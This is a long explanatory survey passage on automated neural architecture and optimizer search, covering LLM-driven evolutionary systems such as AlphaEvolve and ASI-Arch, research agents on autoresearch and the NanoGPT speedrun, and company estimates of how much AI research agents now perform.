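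The table also can't show that automated proposals are worse on average than human ones. Far more people have designed Transformers by hand than have searched for them with programs. If searches produced only a few per cent of all proposals, they would supply only a few per cent of the adopted parts even if their proposals were just as good.

### Comparing the two search budgets

Nobody has measured how much computation the research community uses to test designs, so any figure depends on assumptions. The largest automated effort described so far is VeLO's meta-training, which used about 120,000 chip-days. The next largest is Zoph and Le's original search, which used at most 22,400.

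The estimate for the community depends on guesses about how many researchers worked on architectures and training methods in an average year from 2017 to 2025, and how many chips each kept busy with experiments. The three sets of guesses below differ widely on purpose.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips in constant use per researcher | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
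| Chip-days over nine years | 1.6 million | 33 million | 263 million |
| Multiple of VeLO's meta-training | 14 | 270 | 2,200 |

Even the low estimate is 14 times VeLO's budget and more than 70 times that of Zoph and Le's search. The estimates treat all chips as equal, which probably understates the gap, since an H100 is far faster than the chips of 2017. But they also overstate the gap by comparing the whole field with one project. Adding up all the automated searches would narrow it, but many were small.

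The speedrun allows a narrower estimate. In the post, the hobbyist advises having 20 bad ideas for every good one. This is a rule of thumb, not a measured failure rate. If it held for all 77 records, and each idea, good or bad, needed ten runs of ten minutes each, including compile time, the total would be about 16,000 runs and 900 GPU-days. Automated searches, such as the one behind AmoebaNet, have often been that large.

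On these assumptions, the people in the speedrun won because they started with better candidates, not because they ran more trials than a program could. Other researchers had already tested rotary encoding, FlexAttention and many other techniques. Imported and adapted ideas together made training 20 times as fast, and most of the computation behind them was done outside the speedrun. The community's total computation therefore matters mainly because researchers share the results. An automated search that begins with a fixed list of operations can use only the results that people have built into that list.

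### Why automation might still win

If human researchers are already conducting a large, expensive and poorly organized search, automation should have plenty of room to do better. Lilian Weng argues in the blog post *Neural Architecture Search* that the success of human designs does not mean people have explored the whole space, and that a systematic search would have a better chance of finding the best architecture.

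The history of individual components supports this. Mixtures of experts date from 1991, but the sparse version for large language models came only in 2017. Gated layers appeared in 2016, and Shazeer tested them in the Transformer's feed-forward layer only in 2020. A program that tried old ideas in each new architecture might have made these connections sooner. It could also record every failure and tune every candidate equally. As a small example, Station discovered the ignored setting, which people had neglected to check.

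The weakness in Weng's argument is that a systematic search covers only the space it is given, and the cell search spaces did not include attention. To compete with the whole community, an automated system would have to read new papers and code, choose which ideas to import, and add operations that nobody had listed in advance.

Language models can at least read existing research. The AI company Prime Intellect let coding agents work on an optimizer-only version of the speedrun and published logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving.

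## Language models that evolve architectures and optimizers

Language models can replace random mutation in an evolutionary search. The model reads a program and its score and writes a new version, so the search can go beyond a fixed list of operations. The model also draws on the published literature, which earlier searches could use only through the choices people built into them. Google has used such a system to speed up Gemini's training by rewriting low-level code. Other systems have designed new architectures and optimizers that beat human designs in their developers' own tests, mostly by small margins and on models of up to about a billion weights.

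### Better mutations in an open space

Random edits to a program are rarely useful, as the searches behind Lion and AutoML-Zero showed. A language model can instead make an edit for a reason, such as adding a gate because one improved a similar layer.

Results on NAS-Bench-201, another lookup-table benchmark, suggest that this knowledge saves many trials. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the test accuracies of many methods on it. The best architecture in the space scores 94.37% on CIFAR-10. After 500 candidates, random search averaged 93.70% and regularized evolution, AmoebaNet's method, averaged 93.92%. GENIUS, which asks a language model for architectures, reached 93.79% after ten candidates, and CoLLM-NAS, another method based on language models, reached 94.37% after 100. However, the language models' training data may have included the benchmark's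 published results, which could explain some of this advantage.

An open search space also has a drawback, since most code that a language model writes for a new layer still fails. In a test with 120 attempts per system, ASI-Arch, a system built for designing architectures, produced a usable result in 37.4% of its attempts. OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system using the same language model, did so in 8.3%.

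### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. A researcher wrote a template for the solution, and a language model repeatedly rewrote a few lines inside it. According to Sequoia Capital's interview with a DeepMind research leader, *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, FunSearch had to test many candidates. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole programs and needs far fewer tests.

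AlphaEvolve works in a loop, which Google Cloud describes in similar terms:

1. People supply a working program and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
2. Gemini models read earlier versions with their scores and propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
4. An evolutionary algorithm picks the versions that the models will combine or change next, and the cycle repeats.

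Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, up to 32.5% faster. Both changes made the same calculations run faster, without altering Gemini's architecture or optimizer.

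Kernels suit this kind of search because, as with phone latency, a program can measure the result directly. It can time a kernel on the real chip at the size the model will use and check its output against the old version, so the search doesn't have to rely on a small proxy to predict how a larger model will behave. Google DeepMind says the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. In a 2026 update, Kohli said AlphaEvolve was also helping Google Cloud customers improve their own machine-learning models.

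### ASI-Arch and its "AlphaGo moment"

Designing a new layer is harder because scoring it requires training a model. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to design new layers with ASI-Arch, a system that mostly used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. It started from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that people had designed and later extended into Gated DeltaNet.

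The system has three roles. The Researcher reads one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and notes on the literature, then writes a new layer. The team condensed these notes from about 100 papers on linear attention into roughly 150 entries. The Engineer trains the new layer and repairs the code if it crashes. The Analyzer compares the result with related designs and records what seems to have helped.

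ASI-Arch ranks candidates by

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

where the first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet and $J$ is a mark between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges novelty, elegance and efficiency. The function $\sigma$ gives 0.5 for no improvement and can never exceed 1, so even an enormous improvement in loss adds less than 0.17 to the fitness. The judge marks on a scale of 1 to 10, on which DeltaNet gets 5 and Gated DeltaNet 10. Moving from 5 to 10 adds 0.19. The judge's opinion can therefore outweigh any gain in loss, and a design might rank highly because its description is persuasive. Xu and colleagues intended the judge to matter more late in the search, to keep the designs varied.

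The search trained 1,773 candidates, each with 20 million parameters, on a billion tokens apiece. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both measured performance and the judge's score. The team retested about 150 at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days, roughly a quarter of what AmoebaNet's 2018 search used.

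The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. It compared the new designs to move 37, which astonished experts when Google's Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016. It also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of record-setting designs grew in proportion to compute. Readers objected that the differences in scores were small enough to be due to chance, that a linear trend in one experiment is not a law, and that the winning designs were elaborate combinations of familiar gates. The current version drops the title and the AlphaGo comparison but still presents the trend as evidence that more compute reliably brings more discoveries.

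The line counts designs that pass a threshold, so it shows little about how good they are. Three quarters of all candidates had already beaten DeltaNet in the first stage, so the threshold was low. The results at 1.3 billion weights are more informative. The table gives average accuracy on 14 tests, along with speed and memory use on the same hardware.

| Design | Accuracy | Training speed (tokens per second) | Speed reading a prompt (tokens per second) | Peak memory |
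|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | 5,063 | 23,162 | 11.4 GB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46% | 4,959 | 22,413 | 11.5 GB |
| Mamba2 | 51.38% | 4,476 | 12,725 | 11.3 GB |
| Five ASI-Arch designs | 51.11–52.01% | 3,426–4,168 | 11,932–13,589 | 16.3–22.8 GB |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that their best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, another human design. But that was the best of five results, which averaged 0.56 points above DeltaNet and 0.22 above Mamba2, and one of the five was below Mamba2. At this scale, a different random start can change accuracy by two points or more. Gated DeltaNet scored below DeltaNet, which it was meant to improve, mostly because of a low score on one test, BoolQ.

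The perplexity results are stronger evidence that the designs learn more from each token. All five had a lower perplexity than DeltaNet on Wikipedia text, and the best reached 15.77 against DeltaNet's 17.00. However, they trained 18% to 32% more slowly and used at least 42% more memory. Every design trained on the same number of tokens, so DeltaNet did not get the extra training that its speed would have allowed. It is unclear whether any of the five would outperform DeltaNet with equal computing time.

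ASI-Arch also turned its findings into general rules and applied them to three other families of layers. In models with 340 million weights, average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA (an older type of linear attention), 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. The rules seemed to add less to families that people had already refined more.

Later systems have continued this work on linear attention. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the loop to training data and training algorithms, again with about 150 entries from 100 papers. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) runs 16 GPT-6 Astra researcher agents for 80 rounds. The agents propose ideas one at a time to avoid repeating each other, and after the first 16 rounds a rule determines which agent works next. They search with models of about 150 million weights, seven times as many as in ASI-Arch's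 first stage, and start from a newer human design, Gated DeltaNet-2. People still limit what the search can change. The agents can write any code for the layer's memory, but the depth, width and feed-forward layers stay fixed.

### Arranging layers and writing new ones

Two experiments at Meta show how the difficulty depends on the task. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had one set of agents arrange known parts and another write new mechanisms.

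In the first experiment, called AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to combine basic building blocks into models with a few million weights. Pepe and colleagues then enlarged the best arrangements to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The result was 14 architectures, some of them Transformers and others hybrids of attention and Mamba, a type of layer with a fixed-size memory. At a billion weights, they consistently did better than Llama 3.2, Meta's human-designed Transformer from 2024. The best Transformer improved accuracy by 2.4% and the best hybrid by 3.8%. The new architectures also beat those found by Composer, an earlier search framework.

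Llama 3.2 is a fairly weak baseline, since its design is close to the standard one and hybrids were already common by 2026. Nvidia's hybrid, Nemotron-2, is a stronger baseline. Pepe and colleagues report that one of their hybrids improved 23% faster with scale than Nemotron-2, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid.

In the second experiment, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for long texts. On the Long Range Arena benchmark, their best designs came within 2.3% of the human record for matching documents and within 2.6% for classifying text. The agents also wrote training scripts, and one beat the best published score on a benchmark based on Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project.

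Pepe and colleagues call the two experiments "a clear step toward recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that designs better AI. The results for new mechanisms are more modest than this suggests. The agents beat people at arranging existing parts but only came close to matching them at inventing attention mechanisms. Jet-Nemotron and LFM2 had already shown the same strength in arranging parts, without using language-model agents.

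### AgentNAS: a search space written by a language model

If classical search is good at combinations and language models know the literature, it makes sense to divide the work. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, do this with AgentNAS, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has three phases:

1. The language model studies the data and proposes architectures, up to eight at a time. Each trains for 30% of its planned length. After at most 160 candidates, the eight best train fully, and the winner becomes the seed.
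2. The model cuts the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. The seed's overall depth and layout mostly stay the same.
3. Regularized evolution tests combinations of the alternatives, again with at most 160 candidates.

Twenty slots with eight options each allow $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, networks. The DARTS space is about the same size, but here a language model writes a new space for every task. An early version with a slot for every operation would have allowed about $10^{90}$ networks, so Jeong and colleagues switched to larger pieces.

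The 17 tasks used to test AgentNAS included audio, medical signals and satellite data. AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of them. The published results include those from human expert designs and earlier searches. The table gives the test errors for five of the tasks.

| Task | Best published result | Language model's seed | After classical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 19.39% | 16.74% | 15.50% |
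| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 48.23% | 45.08% | 38.71% |
| Language | 2.08% | 0.85% | 0.49% |
| CIFARTile | 7.72% | 11.20% | 8.48% |
| MultNIST (arithmetic on pictures of digits) | 1.90% | 3.54% | 3.53% |

The seed alone beat the best published result on 10 tasks. Classical search added only one more win, but it lowered the error on 15 of the 17 tasks, sometimes by a lot. Jeong and colleagues also found that the language model improves quickly and then stalls, and that evolution can continue from there. Weaker language models could still design good seeds but sometimes failed to write a usable search space.

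Memory of published solutions is less likely to explain these results than those on NAS-Bench-201, because the model wasn't told what the data represented in seven of the tasks. It could inspect the data, but it worked out the true subject of only one task. Conventional searches still had the best result on four of those seven. The main results come from a single run per task, and every network had to fit on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, so they provide little evidence about large language models.

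### OPTScientist: a new optimizer in a restricted language

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts its agents to writing optimizers in a small language made for the purpose, rather than letting them search an open space. The language has modules for a step's direction and scale, the stored averages and so on. It is also typed, so before training starts, a compiler can check whether each quantity is a number, a row or a matrix and reject any program that mixes them up. These modules can approximate AdamW, Lion, Muon and Shampoo.

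A Theorist agent suggests a hypothesis, a Designer agent turns it into several programs, an Engineer agent compiles and tests them, and a Reviewer agent scores the results. If repeated failures suggest that the language is too narrow, the Reviewer can ask for a small extension, such as an operator that blends two updates smoothly.

Candidates that do well on a small Transformer move up through progressively larger ones. This guards against a problem in Lion's search, where optimizers that did well on small models could fail on larger ones. The score depends mainly on whether a candidate reaches the largest stage and how it performs there, and the Reviewer subtracts points for heavy memory use and instability. Short tests can still favour fragile optimizers, so Li and colleagues used long training runs to pick the final winner.

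The winner, RS-MR, starts from Muon's central idea of orthogonalizing the update matrix. It also evens out the size of the matrix's rows, then damps the whole update and gently scales individual blocks up or down. AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output layer and all other non-matrix weights. In Li and colleagues' own pretraining tests, RS-MR consistently did better than Muon and needed only slightly more memory.

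That makes RS-MR a refinement of Muon, and the list of modules already included orthogonalized directions, row normalization and blockwise operations. Swish came out of its search in a similar way. RS-MR's lead over Muon in its inventors' own tests also needs confirmation. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, and RS-MR's lead over Muon could shrink in the same way.

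### Whether recombination is a weakness

A common objection to these systems is that they only recombine published ideas. The most direct evidence comes from ASI-Arch, where Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of every component in the designs. About 52% of the components came from the literature and 38% from the system's own earlier experiments, while 10% were original. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of the components were original. These designs also relied more on gates and convolutions than the rest. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, 2026) likewise describes a loop that "applies and combines known techniques".

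Language models can hurt a search by narrowing it to familiar designs. Yoshimura and colleagues at Sony argue that the models keep proposing a small set of patterns from their training data. Their system, LLMasTool, collects modules from existing code and lets an ordinary algorithm decide what kind of edit to make, and often where. The language model only fills in the details, and some prompts even ask it to depart from its usual choices. LLMasTool improved on earlier search methods by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10, 1.83 on CIFAR-100 and 2.68 on a small version of ImageNet, and it found better designs when it relied less on the language model. Part of the gain probably comes from its larger search space, because methods confined to NAS-Bench-201 cannot exceed 94.37% on CIFAR-10 and several had nearly reached that limit.

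The usual reply is that people mostly recombine existing ideas too. Most of the NanoGPT speedrun's progress came from imported or adapted ideas, and SwiGLU combined an existing gate with an existing activation function. A good search may not even need originality. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, such as planning routes and finding equations, and analysed 72,000 candidates. Models that produced more novel candidates did not get better final results. The successful models made frequent small improvements near the best solutions they had found.

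This study is limited as evidence about architecture because none of its eight tasks involved designing a network, and the models were mostly from 2024 or 2025. The frequency of improvements also partly determines the final result, since a run that keeps improving will tend to end well. Still, the study's findings fit with those from LLMasTool better than they first appear to, because Zhang and colleagues found that novelty helped when the search stayed close to good solutions, and LLMasTool makes unusual edits to architectures that already work.

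The reply is convincing for ordinary progress, because a system that combines published ideas quickly and tests them fairly would be useful even if it never invented anything. The reply is less convincing for rare inventions such as attention or Muon, which gave other researchers something new to combine. ASI-Arch depends on its reading list for such inventions. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5, instead of people, compile the list, the search did about as well, but people had still written most of the listed papers.

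### Use in released models

Google used AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication kernel to train Gemini, which is the clearest case of such a system's work reaching a released model. Moonshot AI similarly used an early Kimi K3 to write kernels for the final model. In both cases, the kernels made an existing design run faster.

Agent-designed layers have been slower to catch on, even among researchers. *Linear Attention Architectures*, a 2026 comparison, covers DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, none of which came from ASI-Arch. The GPT-6 Astra research team also compares its designs with the last three. Closed laboratories could be using agent-designed layers without saying so. ASI-Arch's designs are freely available, but a developer who adopted one would have to accept slower training and higher memory use for an accuracy gain that might be noise.

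## Research agents that edit the training script

A research agent is a language model that proposes, codes, runs and judges machine-learning experiments in a loop. Systems like ASI-Arch manage a population of designs and divide the work among several roles. In 2026 many researchers tried a simpler setup, in which they gave one agent a working training script and let it edit the script freely. These agents are good at tuning settings and combining published methods. On one small benchmark, the best agent closed most of the gap between an ordinary recipe and the human record, but it used no fundamentally new method.

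### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It needs a file that the agent may edit, a score to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The agent edits the file, trains a small model and checks its loss on validation text. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else.

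Karpathy let the agent work on a 12-layer model for two days, during which it ran about 700 experiments and kept about 20 changes. The changes also worked on a 24-layer model, where together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand for a long time, so the saving is respectable.

Most of the changes Karpathy listed were tuning. The agent adjusted AdamW's averaging constants, the weight-decay schedule and the starting weights. It widened attention windows that he had forgotten to tune and added regularization to a set of embeddings that had none. The change closest to design also corrected an oversight in an existing design. Karpathy's code normalized queries and keys without rescaling them afterwards, which spread attention over too many tokens, and the agent added a multiplier in the attention layers to sharpen it.

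Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, which large laboratories had used for years. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. But a conventional tuning program could have found most of the changes he listed if someone had given it the right settings to search.

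### Agents against classical tuning

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on autoresearch's task. They gave nine methods 24 hours each on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and repeated every search three times. Each trial trained a model with about 50 million weights for five minutes. The score was the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of unseen text. Karpathy's starting settings scored about 0.991.

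Most of the methods could change only 14 settings, which a program had extracted from the script. These settings included the model's depth and width, the batch size, several learning rates, the schedule and the pattern of attention windows. Ferreira and colleagues chose the allowed range for each.

Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. TPE compares the values used in good and bad trials, then picks new values more typical of the good ones. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, which it gradually moves and stretches towards the best results. SMAC predicts scores with a collection of decision trees.

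Another four used a language model. One agent chose values for the 14 settings, and another could rewrite the training code freely, as in autoresearch. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well untested settings will perform.

The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. In 30% of trials, the language model receives CMA-ES's proposal, along with the centre, spread and correlations of the CMA-ES distribution, and may replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES updates its distribution using every result, including those from the replacements.

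The table gives the average best score and the standard deviation across the three searches. Qwen is an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. Memory failures are trials that ran out of memory on the chip.

| Method | Language model | Bits per byte | Memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
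| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, library version | Qwen | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

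The agent limited to 14 settings barely improved on the starting point because it made tiny changes and stayed in one small region of the search space. LLAMBO explored widely but kept proposing models too large for the chip, even though its prompt listed all the earlier failures.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that pure language-model agents do not beat the best classical methods. But with Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent was only 0.0002 behind TPE, effectively a tie, since repeated searches vary by far more than that. Centaur's lead over TPE with Qwen is also within that variation. Its larger lead with Opus 4.6 is the best evidence that the two approaches are complementary.

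The tie between TPE and the code-editing agent counts against Karpathy's argument. The agent could rewrite the whole script, and the comparison did not count its language model's response time, yet it did no better than TPE, which adjusted only 14 values. Five-minute trials may favour tuning, since a new layer often needs new settings before it shows any benefit. Newer language models might also do better.

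### When the choice of architecture matters most

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from 10,469 experiments. Over 27 days, two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for a network that could recognize collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the remaining settings explained 6%. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75%, and a different network scored highest.

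But the agents picked architectures from a list of 120 combinations, built from six frozen pretrained networks for extracting features from the frames, five layer designs for combining the frames over time, and four ways of pooling the results. The 100 best experiments all used V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, and 92 of the 100 worst used DINOv3, which was trained on still images. Much of the 94% therefore reflects the advantage of a video-trained network on a video task.

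The percentage also depends on which networks are on the list. If one of them is very unsuitable, the choice of network will explain most of the variation. Ferreira and colleagues searched among variants of a single good Transformer, so there was less to gain from changing the architecture. The two studies are compatible, and agents in neither study invented new kinds of layer that outperformed human-designed ones.

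The agents chose better than chance. After 50 experiments, their best average precision (a score that reaches 1 when all collision clips rank above all others) was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for configurations drawn at random from the full space. Part of the campaign's progress came from fixing four software bugs, as scores jumped each time one was fixed. Li therefore based the comparison on the 3,003 experiments that followed the last fix.

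### Agents on the speedrun's optimizer track

The NanoGPT speedrun has a separate track for optimizers. Contestants can change the optimizer, schedule, starting weights and related settings, but not the model or the data. The winner is whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps, so the track directly tests whether agents can improve on Muon.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of such runs in May, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The runs used about 14,000 H200 hours, or 580 GPU-days. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, while the best human entry needed 2,990.

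Much of this came from other contestants' work. Both of the best recipes included Contra-Muon, a variant that a person had published during the contest. Claude found Contra-Muon only because the team had to restart Claude after it stopped working, and it then checked for new entries. In another round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

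The team intervened about 100 times in all, often just to check on progress. The agents also made basic mistakes. They sometimes rejected new optimizers, including Shampoo and SOAP, before trying suitable learning rates. They kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Claude finally tested removing parts of its recipe, it found that some were harmful, and dropping them saved about 20 steps.

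Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a stricter test that the company ran in August with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better result existed. The human record was 2,600 steps by then. A result counted only if the average loss of eight training runs beat the target by a set margin.

The table shows six of the models. The company ran 153 searches, usually at least three per model, and after about a day continued only the most promising one.

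| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

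Fable 5 finished ahead of Opus 5 partly because it ran for much longer. After 24 hours, the two were 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of 54 steps between two runs of the same model. The gap between these two and the weakest models is too large to be due to chance.

Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, so they differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or because their own code had a bug. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

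Kimi K3 also tried to improve Muon's Newton–Schulz step. It wrote a small simulation and found coefficients that brought every singular value to within 0.1% of 1. The usual coefficients leave the values between 0.68 and 1.13. In actual training, the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890, so Kimi K3 rejected the change. A difference that small could be noise, but the test showed no obvious gain from better orthogonalization.

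None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards small improvements to a known recipe. The agents worked offline, but their training data had included much of the human research. But most human records in the main speedrun also came from imported or adapted ideas. The August test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

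### Comparing agents and people by cost

METR has compared the cost-effectiveness of agents and people on the main speedrun. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones, because agents run out of improvements sooner.

METR interviewed two regular contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent more than $10,000, mostly on computing time for experiments. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the top of that range, an agent made training about 1.2% faster for the same amount of money people would have needed.

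The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 all disappeared on retesting, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The human cost is a rough estimate, and the experiment measured agents working alone, though most researchers don't use them that way.

### Ten weeks on one design problem

Tuning contests leave little room for design, so a project in Dublin gave an agent a more open task. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) asked it to improve an unusual image Transformer whose attention compares channels of the image data instead of positions in the image. Over ten weeks, the agent tested roughly 100 ideas one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours.

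On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. About 80% of that gain came from the first idea, adding a feed-forward layer to each block. Standard Transformers already have one, so the agent had mostly repaired a weak starting point.

Progress then slowed sharply. Four of the first six ideas worked, with an average gain of 5.7 percentage points, but only six of ideas 14 to 42 worked, with an average gain of 0.17 points. The agent kept adjusting settings after it had exhausted the useful adjustments. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to published papers and told it that it could make deeper changes to the code. The share of ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy improved by another 1.5 points. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the papers helped.

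Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to the rule for accepting changes, which is the same as in autoresearch. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and another by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.5. An agent that tests one change at a time will discard both and never find the combination. Fable 5 avoided this on the speedrun by testing changes in pairs.

The rule does not explain everything. On ImageNet, the agent found a variant of attention that raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. Its next five ideas were small modifications of that variant, and all failed. During those attempts, the agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to "a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small modification.

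Some findings also reversed when the project moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and from 6 million weights to 22 million. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy in the first setting but raised it by 0.8 points in the second. The agent carried its old settings over and had to tune them again. It was more willing to depart from conventional wisdom. Most Transformers use several attention heads, but the agent kept a single head after testing multiple heads twice and getting worse results both times. These results come from one run of one agent, so another run or agent might behave differently.

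### Changing a network while it trains

All these agents wait for a training run to finish before they change the design. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that makes changes during the run. According to doubleAI, the agent inspects the network's internal activity, looks for things the network is failing to learn, and can change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. It often writes a short program and inserts it into the network as a new layer, called a code layer. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the rest of the network and determines how much the network relies on the new layer.

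The agent decides where a layer is needed using a measure of unmet demand that doubleAI calls the phantom gradient. The agent devised this measure itself while working on nanochat. Some of the layers look strange to human designers. One computes gradients of the network's hidden values while the network processes an input, and uses them to correct errors.

The largest improvement was on CLRS-Text, a set of written exercises in classical algorithms such as sorting. A Transformer trained on problems of certain sizes did badly at the sizes in between, even after training for twice as long. Code layers raised its accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. This task suits the method very well because a short program can solve an algorithmic exercise exactly at any size, whereas no such program exists for most patterns in ordinary text.

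In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and modified itself. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%, a gain of only about four problems because each contest has just a few dozen. doubleAI describes the results as early, and it has not shown that code layers help in pretraining a large general-purpose model. Even so, the results are among the clearest examples of agents writing unfamiliar network components.

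### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies now publish estimates of the share of their research that agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

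OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers may have learned to delegate more suitable tasks, so the agents may have improved less than their success rates did.

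Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The estimate weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

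These figures measure labour, and design is only a small part of it. A company could automate nearly all of its coding and monitoring while people still chose every layer and optimizer. But an agent that did very little of the work could also contribute one decisive idea. Faster experiments help people test more of their own designs, which would speed up progress without replacing them.

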